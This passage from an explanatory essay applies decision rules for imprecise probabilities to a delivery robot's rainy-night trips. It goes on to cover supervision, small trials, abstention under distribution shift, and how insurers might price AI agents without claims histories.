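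A third rule, called maximality, rejects an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. Here it rejects none of the four. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) contrasts maximality with E-admissibility, which keeps only options that are best for at least one probability in the range. E-admissibility would reject the fixed payment but still leave three options.

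The robot's operator faces a similar choice if the robot can also travel at half speed. Suppose this halves the collision risk but reduces the value of the trip from 10 to 6.

| Option | Value at 4.6 per 1,000 | Value at 9 per 1,000 | Value at 14 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5.4 | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| Half speed | 3.7 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Stay in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A best guess of 4.6 favours full speed, and a best guess of 9 favours half speed. Staying in has the best worst case. Maximality allows all three options, so a planner that used it would also need a default. If the default is to stay in, the robot goes out only when going out is better at every probability in the range.

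The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes Williamson's objection that comparing options over a range leads to paralysis. Its reply is that some evidence doesn't rank the options, and a belief model should be able to represent that. This supports using the range to describe what the operator knows, but the robot still needs a default, and staying in can also lead to losses. Cancelling 1,000 rainy trips loses the operator 5,400 if the true rate is 4.6, while making them loses 4,000 if it is 14. Cancelling also produces no new records, so the range never narrows.

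Starting with complete ignorance causes a related problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. If the initial probability range for a hypothesis is 0 to 1, it stays 0 to 1 after Bayes' rule is applied to any ordinary evidence. A planner that starts by treating every level of risk as possible would learn nothing from a million safe trips. Its designers have to exclude some possibilities at the start, usually by referring to a broader reference class.

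Adam Elga raised a further objection about sequences of decisions. One bet on a coin of unknown bias loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and a second does the reverse. Either could be a bad bet, so a cautious agent might refuse both, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reply that certain decision rules for probability ranges forbid refusing both. Others think refusing both is permissible. The example gives planners a good reason to evaluate a whole policy when the same unknown affects many trips.

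### Asking a person or taking a reversible step

Adding a new option can settle a decision that the rules leave open. Suppose a remote operator can watch the crossings for 2 per trip and would prevent half the collisions. The supervised trip is then worth 8 − 500p, which is 5.7 at a rate of 4.6 per 1,000 and 1 at a rate of 14. At every probability in the range, this is better than staying in or travelling at full or half speed, so the supervised trip is the best choice under all three rules and nobody has to agree on a reference class.

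In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose reviewing an AI agent's action only if the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of the review. For the robot, the avoided loss is 500p, so supervision is worth its cost above 4 collisions per 1,000 trips. This calculation depends on the remote operator staying alert through hundreds of uneventful crossings.

Xu and colleagues give each of an agent's actions an irreversibility score between 0 and 1 and multiply the rest of the action's risk score by that number. Reading a file scores 0, editing a file under version control 0.1, deleting something that can be restored 0.7, sending an email 0.8 and permanent deletion 1. These are assumed defaults, and a deployment with good backups could lower some of them. The ranking helps when no class fits because engineers can often judge how much damage an error would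 do without knowing how often errors occur. An agent changing a database could run the change on a copy first, and the robot could go to the end of the street and turn back if its cameras performed badly.

Stopping partway through a task can be dangerous. A robot that stops in the middle of a road crossing may cause the collision that stopping was meant to prevent, whereas handing over control at the kerb would leave a person time to decide. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies agents that hand a task to an expert when the environment no longer behaves as it did in training. No method can guarantee good results under arbitrary shifts unless it makes assumptions about the shift or sometimes declines to act.

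### The value of a small trial

Suppose the engineers think there is a two-thirds chance that rain is harmless, with a rate of 5 per 1,000, and a one-third chance that it is dangerous, with a rate of 20 per 1,000. The average is 10 per 1,000, so going and staying in are equally good given what they know now. The operator expects 1,000 rainy night trips this year. It could try 100 and then decide about the other 900.

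| Collisions in 100 trips | Chance of this result | Chance that rain is dangerous | Average value of each later trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 10% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 29% | 31% | 0.4 |
| 2 or more | 26% | 77% | −6.5 |

The operator should continue after no collisions or one, and stop after two or more. The trial trips break even on average, so under this rule the trial is worth as much as the later trips, which is 900 × (0.45 × 3.5 + 0.29 × 0.4), or about 1,500. Knowing from the start whether rain is dangerous would be worth 3,333, because the operator would make all 1,000 trips if it were harmless and none if it were dangerous.

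This trial is much shorter than the 299 uneventful trips needed to satisfy the upper bound, and it allows for a collision. But if rain is dangerous, the trial will result in two collisions on average. That may be acceptable if a collision would only dent the robot, but not if it could injure a child. Supervising the trial would reduce the danger, but the count would then have to include the remote operator's interventions as well as collisions.

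If someone assigns a single probability to each outcome, free information never lowers the expected value of their decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this guarantee is weaker for someone who uses ranges of probabilities, because some evidence widens a range. The trial could do this if it showed that collisions depended on a feature nobody had considered.

### How well systems abstain under shift

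Abstaining helps only if a system does it in the right cases. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods that attach a 95% range to each prediction, using seven engineering datasets. Some used conformal prediction, which sets the width of the range from errors on held-out cases. When the test cases resembled the training data, the conformal methods' ranges contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts away from the training data, such as concrete older than any in that data, the ranges from the 11 methods that always gave one contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average.

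The twelfth method applies importance weights to the held-out cases and abstains when too few of them carry meaningful weight. It abstained on 85% of cases under the hardest shifts, and on 98% in the datasets where the new cases lay entirely outside the training range. Abstaining was usually right because the data couldn't support an answer. But when the method did give a range for the older concrete, the range contained the true strength only 67% of the time. Lawal and colleagues also note that the method can't detect a concept shift. The method's error rate is meaningful only alongside its abstention rate, because a method that answers 2% of questions has little practical use even if its answers are good.

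Many systems abstain when they have few similar records. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, shows that this works when the problem is missing data but can fail when conditions have changed. As a system becomes more selective, the decisions it still makes should become more accurate. In tests on film ratings split by date, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings broke this pattern three times, as often as abstaining at random. Scores based on how recent the data were, or on disagreement between models, broke it once or twice. A robot that counted its records would correctly abstain on rainy nights, for which it has few records, but its confidence would stay high after a software release because of 10,000 night trips driven with the old version.

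Image classifiers show a similar weakness. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that as images became more corrupted, classifiers got worse at separating easy cases from hard ones when deciding whether to abstain, so the answers they gave included more confident errors.

Language models often answer when they should abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better, and extra training in reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that removing two thirds of a video's frames only modestly changed Google Gemini's confidence in its answers. Training a model to abstain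 may not fix this. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent benefit of such training came largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

An operator therefore shouldn't rely only on a model's own confidence. A separate program can run simple checks, such as whether tonight's rainfall exceeds the heaviest in the log or whether the current software version has made enough trips.

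### Insuring AI agents without a claims history

Insurers face these problems when a company asks them to cover an AI agent that can issue refunds or change databases. They have almost no past claims to use, and new models quickly make old records out of date. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose estimating each part of the expected loss from a different source:

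- For the cost of an incident, insurers can use similar incidents that didn't involve AI. A chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal liability as an employee who does so. Testers who attack the system can also find out how bad a failure could get.
- For the frequency of incidents, insurers can test the particular system on simulated versions of its normal work.
- For exposure, they can measure how much the customer uses the agent, instead of relying on the company's revenue.

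The insurer multiplies these three figures, adjusts for the system's safeguards, its sector and the risk of many simultaneous claims, and adds a profit margin. Trout and colleagues argue that tests are better than industry-wide averages because they distinguish between systems built on the same model and evaluate the current version.

The zero-event problem also affects tests. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 simulated tasks without leaking customer data. The upper bound is 3 leaks per 10,000 tasks, so an agent that performs 100,000 tasks a year could still leak data up to 30 times a year. The simulation may also omit whatever causes leaks in real use. Tests are therefore much better for estimating the cost of common, inexpensive errors than of rare, expensive ones.

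Xu and colleagues use assumed loss scenarios because no history of settled claims for AI agents exists. They check the scale of the losses against 31 public cases, mostly from related fields. These range from an $812 award against Air Canada over its chatbot's false information to a projected $2.3 billion cost from a cyberattack on the payment firm Change Healthcare. They use the cases to judge how large losses can be, but not how often they happen. Famous disasters would be a very poor reference class for frequency because periods without losses go unreported.

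In one example, an agent changes a live database without a trial run. The method gives it a 22.1% chance of failure and, with $29,200 at stake, an expected loss of $6,453. The premium is higher, at $12,324, because it includes a charge for extreme losses. The 22.1% comes from an assumed formula that turns a risk score into a probability. Changing one constant from −3 to −4 would reduce the chance of failure to 9.4% and the expected loss to about $2,760. An insurer should report that range and check whether it changes the decision to offer cover.

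The paper's other results depend on similar assumptions. In simulated data, pricing each task separately instead of charging everyone the same premium reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. On records of 1,000 real coding tasks, reviewing the riskiest 18.8% reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. But the researchers used their own rules to assign the dollar losses in both tests. Experts accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are reasonable but doesn't show that real claims would match them.

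Selling more policies doesn't remove the risk of a fault that many customers share. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If a faulty update has a 1% chance of costing every customer $1,000, the average loss per customer has a standard deviation of about $100, whether the insurer has a thousand customers or a million. Both papers therefore recommend limits, exclusions or government support for such losses.

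Xu and colleagues would insure an agent only in a defined role, with fixed tasks, limited permissions and comparable records. They think cover for open-ended agents should wait, because an insurer can't tell which past cases resemble what such an agent will do next. Limiting what an agent may do can therefore create a reference class where none existed. The robot's operator could do the same by fixing the software version, the route and the maximum rainfall, then collecting records under those conditions before allowing any others.
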